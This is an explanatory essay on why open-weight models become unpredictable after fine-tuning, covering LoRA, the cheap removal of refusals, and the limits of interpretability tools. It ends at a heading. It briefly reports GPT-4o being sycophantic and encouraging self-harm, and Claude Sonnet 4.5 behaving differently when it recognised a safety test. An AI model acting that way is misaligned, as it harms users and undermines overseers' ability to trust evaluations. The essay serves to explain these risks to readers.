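# Opaque neural networks and the unpredictability of fine-tuned open-weight models

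## Weights, fine-tuning and open release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the learned numbers that determine what the model computes, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and train it further. This further training is called fine-tuning, and it usually uses far less data than the original training. People fine-tune open-weight models to work in languages the developer neglected, to handle one company's documents, or to remove the model's refusals. The results can surprise even the person who ran the training, because nobody yet understands large neural networks well enough to predict from the weights what a given round of training will do.

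### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Most of what a user downloads is a very long list of numbers, called weights, arranged in tables (matrices). The weights stay the same from one query to the next. As the network processes an input, it computes other numbers, called activations, which depend on that input. If $x$ is a list of activations and $W$ is a matrix of weights, the basic step is the multiplication $Wx$, which yields a new list of activations for the next step. The weights are like the positions of the sliders on a mixing desk, and the activations are like the sound passing through it.

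Nearly all large language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how information moves through one. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream. The stream then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Each layer takes the current stream as its input and adds its output back in:

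$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attention}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

An unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Attention layers move information between tokens. Each consists of many heads working in parallel, and each head takes information from one token's stream and adds it to another's. MLP layers work on one token's stream at a time. Elhage and colleagues show what these layers contribute by removing them all. A transformer with no layers must predict the next token from the current one alone, so the best it can learn is which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

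This design makes it hard to change one part of a transformer without affecting others. Every layer works on the running total of what the earlier layers added (the residual stream), so changing one early matrix changes the input to every later layer. The stream also has limited capacity. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the network ends up storing features in overlapping directions (superposition).

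### Pretraining and later training

A network starts with random weights. In pretraining, it processes a very large body of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch, the training program computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would have made the actual next token more probable, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, the leading models have more than a trillion weights and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained for a particular role, such as that of an assistant who answers questions and declines some of them.

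Supervised fine-tuning keeps the procedure and swaps the data. The trainer collects pairs of a prompt $x$ and a desired response $y$, then adjusts the weights to make the desired responses more probable. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\Phi$ stands for all the weights and $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the response. Training begins at the pretrained weights $\Phi_0$ and ends at $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$. Everything that fine-tuning does to a model is in that difference, $\Delta\Phi$.

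Reinforcement learning does not require the trainer to supply the desired responses. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable. The trainer specifies what counts as success but not how the model should achieve it. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, and training used the difference between each attempt's score and the average for its problem. If each attempt yields one bit, right or wrong, the whole run supplies only about 320,000 bits, whereas supervised examples supply information with every token.

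Developers use both methods before release, to turn a base model into an assistant and to train it to decline harmful requests. Someone who downloads the model can apply the same methods to its weights. The developer's safety training is an earlier $\Delta\Phi$ with no special status in the file, and further training adds another.

### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning of a large model is expensive, since the trainer must hold in memory not only every weight but also its gradient and some running statistics. Hu and colleagues, at Microsoft, found a way around most of this cost. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it, in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

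$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. $r$ is the rank, and the trainer chooses a small value for it. Implementations also multiply $BA$ by a constant. $B$ starts as all zeros, so training begins with exactly the original model.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix, for example, has 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ each have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so the trainer adjusts 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the original count.

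Adding $BA$ to $W$ can change all 16.8 million weights, not just that percentage of them, because $BA$ is itself a 4096 by 4096 matrix. The low rank restricts which changes are possible, but it does not make them small, let alone make the change in behaviour small.

For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model of 2020, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. When they adapted only some of the attention matrices at rank 4, the file stored for each fine-tuned version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Anyone who has the original model can apply this file by adding $BA$ to the model's weights, and can undo the change by subtracting it.

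For most purposes, LoRA works as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines tested ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models, and LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples. In reinforcement learning it matched even at rank 1. This fits the arithmetic above, since a rank-1 update to an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million adjustable numbers and has to hold about 320,000 bits of information. LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning when the dataset exceeded LoRA's capacity. It also did worse when applied only to the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues had done.

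In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with markedly different structures, even when the resulting models score equally well. Two derivatives (models made by changing another model's weights) can therefore perform equally well on the task their makers cared about even though their weights were changed in different ways.

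Fine-tuning no longer requires much expertise. *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, gives simple instructions for reproducing the Thinking Machines results with about 67% of the computation that full fine-tuning takes.

### What release gives away

Open weights differ from open source. Open-source software comes with its source code, the form in which programmers write and edit it, under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it. Weights are the product of a training run, and a developer can publish them while withholding the data and code that produced them. A downloader can then change the model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. Licences also vary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as having unrestricted open weights and Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B as having open weights with restricted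 use. Licence restrictions are legal limits and do not technically prevent a model from running.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send queries through an interface. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, this lets the developer watch for misuse, check who its customers are and shut out those who break the rules. The developer can also put filters around the model to catch dangerous requests and answers. Filters can be published alongside open weights, but users can leave them off.

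A developer that keeps its weights closed can also withdraw a faulty update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models, and outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report has over 3 million downloads a month. If someone finds a fault in that model, OpenAI can publish a corrected version, but users have to choose to switch. Hosting sites can remove the old file, which makes it much harder to get, but copies that people have already downloaded will still work.

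A developer that releases a model's weights also loses control over how others change the model. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and their filters on customers' training data may be easy to get around. But the training happens on the developer's machines, where the developer can inspect the data, test the result and refuse to run it. When someone fine-tunes a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer may never learn that the modified version exists.

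The developer's loss of control over released weights also benefits users. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the developer's options as "lost permanently" on release. It also lists the benefits of private hosting, with no data going back to the provider, and a dependable base that no provider can alter or retire. Safety researchers need weights to study. A hospital that builds on a downloaded model can count on it not to change overnight because the developer cannot modify the hospital's copy, even to repair it.

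### The hazard of cheap fine-tuning

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) argue in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that two trends are increasing hazard. They use the term to mean how severe and widespread the sources of harm are, leaving aside how exposed or vulnerable people are to them. First, fine-tuning requires fewer computing resources, because of LoRA and techniques such as storing weights at lower numerical precision, which together with LoRA cut memory needs 15-fold. Second, it is getting easier for many people to share the work, by training across scattered computers or by merging separately fine-tuned models. For example, one group might train a model on a language and another on a task, and the merged model can then do the task in that language.

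The first concern about cheaper fine-tuning is misuse. Chan and colleagues consider people with a motive to do harm, ranked by how much they would gain on balance from trying. Cheaper fine-tuning doesn't change the motive, but it may lower the cost of an attack if a fine-tuned model can coach the attacker, and more people would then find an attack worthwhile. Defenders also get cheaper tools. Chan and colleagues judge that attackers benefit more, but say the balance is very uncertain in fields such as cybersecurity.

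Cost-sharing mainly makes oversight harder. It increases the number of models that someone should test, and good tests take time and paid experts. It is hard to see who would make a loose collective of developers, some of them anonymous, bear that expense.

The argument implies that attacks will increase but includes no estimate of how much. It also takes real benefits into account, including models for minority languages and research that requires access to weights. Although it is more about misuse and oversight than unpredictability, it also implies that the hazards of releasing a model are hard to predict. If only a handful of rich organisations could afford to fine-tune a model, its developer could make a decent guess at who would do it and why. Once almost anyone can afford to, part of the hazard comes from changes to the weights that nobody has made yet, and at release the developer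 can test only the unchanged model.

### How close open models are to the best

Chan and colleagues' main example was a small group planning a chemical attack, though they conceded that the models of 2023 did not seem to help much with that. In cybersecurity, at least, open-weight models can now help substantially. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

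Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a composite index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind the true frontier could be longer.

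The gap between open and closed models also varies with the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured it in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were public. AISI's July estimate for cybersecurity was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones, perhaps because public questions end up in training data. On any of these figures, open models that anyone can download and fine-tune will probably match today's closed models within a year.

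### Three separate questions

A developer deciding whether to publish a model, or a company deciding whether to build on one, needs to know what the model computes now. This question concerns one fixed set of weights, and people can investigate it by testing the model or by examining its weights and activations.

The model's behavior after further training is harder to predict because it depends on data that someone else will choose, perhaps years later and with innocent aims. A forecast would have to cover side effects that the person choosing the data never considered.

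Knowing how fine-tuning usually turns out is little help in predicting what an attacker could deliberately make a model do, because the attacker can try many datasets and methods and keep whichever works. The risk depends on the worst result an attacker could achieve with a given amount of money and skill.

An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others, though people often treat it as if it did. If a model refuses every request for help with a cyberattack, that is good evidence about how it behaves now. But it may stop refusing after a clinic fine-tunes it on patient letters, and the knowledge needed for the attack may still be in the weights, where a determined person could extract it.

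## Why having the weights does not explain the model

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it on any input, record every activation, and change any weight to see how the output changes. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a brain. But the file holds billions of weights and no record of what any of them is for. The developer has no such record either, because a training program set the weights rather than a person. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The paper surveys mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from weights and activations how a network arrives at its outputs.

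### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The natural place to start is the single neuron. An MLP layer takes a token's residual stream $x$ and computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are further learned numbers and $\sigma$ is a simple function that, in the original transformer, turned negative values into zero. Each entry of $\sigma(W_1 x + b_1)$ is one neuron. Its row in $W_1$ determines what switches it on, and its column in $W_2$ determines what it adds to the stream.

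Suppose a neuron had a high value whenever the text mentioned the colour blue and stayed near zero otherwise, and forcing its value up made the model write about blue things. A researcher could then label the neuron "blue". Enough such labels would form a glossary for the whole model.

Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, which means that two or more unrelated concepts each activate the same neuron strongly, and that altering it changes the model's behaviour on all of them. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measured how much harder this makes it to label neurons in a small transformer that they trained on children's stories. They had a language model read the passages that most strongly activated a neuron and write a description of it. The language model then used only the description to sort 20 new passages into those that would activate the neuron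 and those that wouldn't. For the neurons of an ordinary transformer, its accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Superposition

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents far more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions in its activation space. There would then be too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

The smallest interesting case has two dimensions and three features. Say the features are that a text is in French, that it is about cooking, and that it is angry. The most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart:

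$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

To check for a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. The dot product of any two different directions here is $\cos 120^\circ = -0.5$. If the text is in French and has neither of the other two features, the activation is $f_1$ and the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero then gives the correct result of 1, 0 and 0.

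If the text is a French recipe, the activation is $f_1 + f_2 = (\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$, and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Both features still register, but at half strength. If the recipe is also angry, the three directions cancel and the activation is $(0, 0)$, the same as for a text with none of the features. So the arrangement works as long as the features seldom occur together, and most properties of text are rare enough for that. Real layers also have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for many directions nearly at right angles to each other, so the interference between any two features can be much smaller than one half.

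The two neurons in this example are the two coordinates. The first has the value 1 for French and −0.5 for both cooking and anger. The second has 0 for French, 0.87 for cooking and −0.87 for anger. Anyone who inspected the neurons one at a time would find the concepts mixed together, although the network arranges them systematically.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons don't establish it, since a 2024 study showed that they can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. There is also good evidence that some features aren't single directions. The cleanest support for superposition comes from a model small enough to control. Korznikov and colleagues gave each MLP layer 8,192 neurons but let only 8 be active at a time, and the resulting neurons were easy to label, scoring 86.6% on the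 sorting test. They then trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate the sparse one, and each dense neuron ended up mixing about 150 of the sparse ones. Compression can therefore produce polysemantic neurons, at least in a five-layer model of children's stories.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If the features are overlapping directions, the way to find them is to look for a set of directions from which every activation can be built using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that learns such a set. It takes an activation $h$ and computes

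$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The list $z$ is longer than $h$, often four to eight times as long, and each entry gives the strength of one candidate feature. The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the features' directions, and $\hat{h}$ is the attempt to rebuild $h$ from them. Training minimises, on average over many activations,

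$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly. The trainer also holds every column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ at length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could shrink $z$ and lengthen the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without using fewer features. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries, with $k$ usually between 32 and 150.

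Sparsity makes this better than taking dot products. In the French recipe example, the dot products for French and cooking were half the correct values. But if only positive amounts of the three directions are allowed, the sparsest way to build that activation is the correct one, with one full unit each of French and cooking. Searching for the sparsest combination for every activation would be too slow in a large model, so the encoder learns to estimate it in one step.

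The features then need names. Usually a language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes a description, and another model tests the description by using it to predict the feature's activity on new text. This has produced millions of labelled features, many of them much easier to interpret than neurons. But $\mathcal{L}$ does not reward features for being understandable or for being used by the model being studied. To show that a feature matters, a researcher has to remove it and see whether the matching behaviour goes away, or add it and see whether the behaviour appears.

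A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in the network. It doesn't describe the step that produced them. A transcoder has the same form but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{in}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{out}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{out}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

A transcoder has to imitate the layer's computation, so its features should correspond more closely to the layer's real parts than an autoencoder's do. Nobody can check this in a normal model, because the real parts are unknown. Korznikov and colleagues were able to check it in their sparse model, where the neurons themselves were the parts. They trained both tools on one layer and compared each true direction with the closest one each tool had found, using cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect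 match. The transcoder averaged 0.709 and the autoencoder 0.465.

A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. In a space of 256 dimensions, that is far better than chance but still a long way from recovering the features. The tools were also given the correct number of features and the number active at once, which nobody can supply for a real model.

### Tracing a computation on a replacement model

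Features in separate layers don't explain the model until someone connects them. Circuit tracing does this with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature detected at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Researchers replace all the model's MLPs with the transcoder to get a replacement model with readable parts.

To study one prompt, the researcher first runs the original model on it and records which tokens each attention head drew on, along with the factors by which the network rescaled its activations. The replacement model then reuses those recorded values instead of computing its own. At each layer the researcher also adds a correction equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong. With all this in place the replacement reproduces the original's activations on that prompt exactly, and the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple sum.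 For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$,

$$A_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} z_s\; v_t^{\top} J_{\ell}\; u_{s,\ell}$$

Here $z_s$ is how active the source is, $u_{s,\ell}$ is what it adds at layer $\ell$, $J_\ell$ describes how the frozen attention carries that addition to the target's position, and $v_t$ is the direction that activates the target. Drawing an arrow for every large $A_{s \to t}$ gives an attribution graph, which usually has too many nodes to read without pruning.

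*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses a well-known example from Claude Haiku 3.5 as its standard of a good explanation. The model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph showed a feature for Texas becoming active before the answer, "Austin". When researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph was a guess about the mechanism, and the intervention could have proved it wrong.

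This accounts for only part of a model's behaviour. On a single prompt the replacement matches the original exactly, but only because the corrections supply whatever is missing. When the transcoders fully replace the MLPs, the replacement's top prediction matches the original's on about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large public collection of text. That result is from 2025 and concerns an 18-layer model. Barez and colleagues still give it in November 2026, noting that systematic studies of how fidelity changes with model size are scarce. They also report that a circuit, the subset of a model's parts that a researcher holds responsible for some behaviour, typically explains 60–80% of the variance in that behaviour, but they cite no study for the range.

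The 50% measures how often a stand-in picks the same next token as the model, whether or not anyone understands the stand-in's features. The 60–80% covers only behaviours that researchers chose to study, and they tend to choose ones that look tractable. Neither number therefore means that researchers understand half or more of what a model does. Results are better in models built to be interpretable. In the sparse story model, circuits with a median of 12 neurons were enough to reproduce individual predictions, and 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reach 95% of the full model's probability on 14 of 15 test prompts.

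This method does not explain the attention heads at all, since it copies their behaviour from the original run. Most circuit methods also explain the choice of a single token, whereas the behaviours that worry people, such as carrying out a plan, take hundreds or thousands of tokens.

And the method is expensive. If a model has $L$ layers and a stream of width $d$, and each layer gets $e \times d$ features, Barez and colleagues give the size of a full set of cross-layer transcoders as

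$$N = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e\,d^2\,(L^2 + 3L)$$

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so with $e = 32$ this comes to about 300 billion numbers to explain a model that has 8 billion.

### Where the explanations break down

The correction terms contain everything a dictionary of features fails to reconstruct, and they have no labels. A rare and dangerous computation could be in these terms without raising the average error much, so a small average error gives little assurance that the features capture it.

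Features can also miss cases they are supposed to detect. A feature for "starts with S" may fail to activate on the word "short", because the autoencoder has learned a separate feature for that word and the sparsity penalty discourages activating both. For this reason alone, a feature labelled "deception" that stays off gives an auditor only weak evidence that the model is not being deceptive.

Two researchers can also train the same autoencoder design on the same model and data, starting from different random numbers, and get substantially different dictionaries of features. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half the features stay the same. Common, clear-cut features tend to recur, but rare ones vary, and hazardous knowledge is likely to be among them. When several dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well, good reconstruction is no reason to think that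 any of them lists the features the model itself uses.

Sensible-looking labels don't show that we understand the model either. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites an experiment in which autoencoders trained on random, untrained networks scored about as well on automatic labelling as autoencoders trained on real models.

Ladner and Althoff's own question was whether an explanation survives rewording. They took published autoencoders and transcoders for five families of open-weight models and recorded the 20 most active features for a sentence. Then they changed the wording and recorded the top 20 again. The mildest change replaced a single word with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database. A stronger one replaced every content word before the point under study, and the strongest had a language model rewrite the whole sentence. Their overlap score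 is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. Averaged over layers, the scores for three of the families were:

| Model and tool | One synonym | All content words | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
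| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Two lists of 20 features share about 11 at a score of 0.37, and 17 or 18 at 0.78. So swapping in one synonym displaced nearly half of the top features from GPT-2's autoencoder, but only two or three from Gemma 2 2B's. The ranking of the tools reverses between the two models, so neither tool is more stable in general. The scores are upper limits because they come from the worst rewordings the search found, and there may be worse ones.

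Ladner and Althoff illustrate the danger with a request about culturing a pathogen, which activates features about pathogens. When the wording changes slightly, the dominant features are about workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

Ladner and Althoff caution that the model is fragile too, since it changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the single-synonym swaps. If the computation really changes, a faithful explanation should change with it. Synonyms from a database can also alter the meaning, and some features track particular words, so even a good tool would not be expected to score perfectly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the instability comes from the tools, but it does show that a label read off one sentence may not hold for the next. That is a problem for anyone who wants to use the labels as an alarm.

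Retraining can fix some of the error. When Ladner and Althoff retrained one of GPT-2's autoencoders against worst-case inputs, their upper bound on its reconstruction error fell by about 90%. Even then, they could prove for only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features that the feature would survive rewording, and they attributed this to GPT-2 itself.

### Explanations in plain English

Features and graphs take a specialist a long time to interpret. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that produces ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ in place of a word and writes a short text $t$ about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to recover the activation.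 Training the two together minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(t)\|_2^2, \qquad t \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The idea is that a text from which the activation can be recovered must contain what was in the activation. On the three Claude models they tested, the texts captured 60–80% of the variance, where 0% is what one would get by always guessing the average activation.

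The formula does not require the text to make sense to a person. To keep it readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the passages that the activations came from. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting from the style of those summaries.

The method has helped trace an unintended side effect of fine-tuning to its source. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbaliser's texts kept mentioning Russian well before the model wrote any, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, faulty fine-tuning data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

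But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts contained false statements about the input at a substantial rate, which further training didn't reduce. For example, a text about a Korean dynasty might name a king who appears nowhere in the passage. Statements about the general theme were more often true than specific details, and statements that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared only once. Anyone can check a statement about the input by comparing it with the input, but no such comparison is possible for a statement about the model's reasoning.

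Šekrst and Geld think there is a more basic problem than a high error rate. Successful reconstruction shows that a text identifies an activation, but the text may do so without describing it, just as a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its plot. They apply this argument to an Anthropic experiment in which a prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the verbaliser's text, converted the edited text back into activations, and found that the model chose odd numbers much more often. They took this as evidence that the text had captured the model's belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may have worked like an extra instruction in the prompt. The result shows that the activation influences the choice, but not whether the activation is a belief.

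Fraser-Taliente and colleagues would accept part of this objection. They recommend the texts as a source of hypotheses and back up their own case studies with other methods. The data fault behind the Russian answers was real, whatever one calls the activations that pointed to it. The objection has force against statements that nobody can check independently.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to guess a book's historical period or an essay writer's native language. The model was usually more accurate when given the verbaliser's texts than when given the original passage, so the texts can reveal knowledge the model has but doesn't report. A short final round of training, in which a judge rewarded true statements and penalised false ones, made the texts considerably more accurate. But the texts became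 vague when they used the judge throughout training.

They also found that long training made the texts worse at revealing the historical period and the steps of a mathematical calculation, even as reconstruction kept improving. This is what one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument, since the training rewards recovering the activation, not informing the reader. Longer training also did not improve results on a test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which these and similar tools were no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

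### Complete understanding or useful partial tools

Researchers disagree about what to do with tools like these. Barez and colleagues, drawing on Neel Nanda and others, describe a pragmatic camp that thinks complete understanding isn't necessary. In this camp's view, researchers should pick tasks that matter for safety and can be tested on today's models, and use whatever methods work, including ones that don't examine the model's internals. The camp's best example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it recognised a safety test. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that suppressed this recognition, so they could see how the model behaved without it and didn't need to know how the recognition worked.

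The ambitious camp wants to reverse-engineer the whole model into a theory that predicts what it will do. Leo Gao argues for this approach on the grounds that partial understanding can't rule out a hidden failure, because the failure may be in the part nobody understands. He proposes to measure progress with tests that get stricter over time, such as whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He concedes that current tools fall far short. Pragmatists can reply that the models are already in use, and a theory that arrives in ten years won't help with them.

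For open-weight models, the ambitious camp seems right about what a developer would need. Before an irreversible release, the developer would like to know that a model lacks dangerous abilities, but testing can only show that it has them. Some of the pragmatists' successes also work less well for open-weight models. Suppressing a direction means intervening while the model runs, and a downloader can leave out that intervention, just as they can leave out a filter. But the pragmatists are the ones with results. Nobody has a complete account of any large language model, so waiting for one before releasing a model would in effect mean never releasing it.

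One possible solution is to build models that are easier to understand from the start. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 does not reduce accuracy if the MLP layers are made about 2.3 times as wide. The extra width would be well worth it if this held for large models, but their evidence comes from 35 versions of a five-layer model. Current open-weight models were also not built this way.

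### One prompt and one set of weights

Even if the tools gave a developer a complete and correct graph of how a model refuses a particular harmful request, the graph would describe only one set of weights, $\Phi_0$, on one prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights to $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$. The graph's frozen attention patterns came from $\Phi_0$, and the transcoders learned their features from $\Phi_0$'s activations, so neither the patterns nor the features are guaranteed to apply to the new weights. More importantly, the graph contains no information about $\Delta\Phi$, which depends on examples that somebody else will choose.

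The mathematics of a single training step shows what is missing. Let $L_a$ be the model's loss (its error) on a training example $a$, and $L_b$ its loss on some other prompt $b$ that the developer cares about. After one small step of size $\eta$ on example $a$, the loss on $b$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\,\eta\;\nabla L_b(\Phi)\cdot\nabla L_a(\Phi)$$

The two gradients are lists with one entry per weight. Training on $a$ makes the model better at $b$ if the gradients point in similar directions, and worse if they point in opposite directions. A graph of how the model handles $b$ shows how activations influence each other, but contains neither gradient. Even someone who had both gradients could predict the effect of only the next training step, because each step changes the weights and therefore the gradients, and fine-tuning often takes thousands of steps.

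The three features in a plane show how training on one feature can affect the others. Suppose that training on French text turns the French direction by 30 degrees towards cooking and leaves the other two directions alone. French and cooking are now at right angles, so a purely French text gives a cooking reading of 0 instead of −0.5. Its anger reading goes from −0.5 to −0.87. Both readings change even though no training example involved cooking or anger. Anyone who knows the turn can calculate these effects from the original arrangement, but the arrangement does not show whether training will turn the direction by 30 degrees, turn it the other way or leave it where it was.

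Understanding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it, either. Barez and colleagues note that when researchers disable a part they have correctly identified, other parts may compensate. General theory has offered little help so far. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, observes that theorems explaining why training converges in very wide networks may not explain how features are learned. Those theorems cover training in which the features barely change, but fine-tuning might change them more. In the meantime, researchers can compare a model's internals before and after training, or look for measurements that predict the result without explaining the mechanism.

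## What fine-tuning changes, and why safety training comes undone

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers to prompts unlike anything in its data, because the network uses the same weights for every prompt. The earlier formula for how one small training step changes the loss on another prompt works for the model's outputs as well. If $f(x)$ is an output on a prompt $x$, such as the score for a particular next token, then a step with learning rate $\eta$ on a training example $x'$ with loss $L(x')$ changes it by approximately

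$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\,\eta\;\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla L(x')$$

Ren (2025) derives a version of this formula in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* and shows that its error is typically of order $\eta^2$. Halving the step therefore halves the effect but cuts the error to about a quarter.

In the simplest case, the loss depends on the weights only through a single output, $f(x')$. The chain rule then splits the formula into two factors:

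$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\,\eta\;\underbrace{\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')}_{\text{overlap}}\;\;\underbrace{\frac{dL}{df(x')}}_{\text{gap}}$$

The overlap is large when the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. The gap is the distance between the model's current answer to the training example and the target, so it is close to zero for an example the model already gets right. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities must sum to one, so making one token more likely makes others less likely. Ren's version includes a third factor to account for this.

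### A model with two weights

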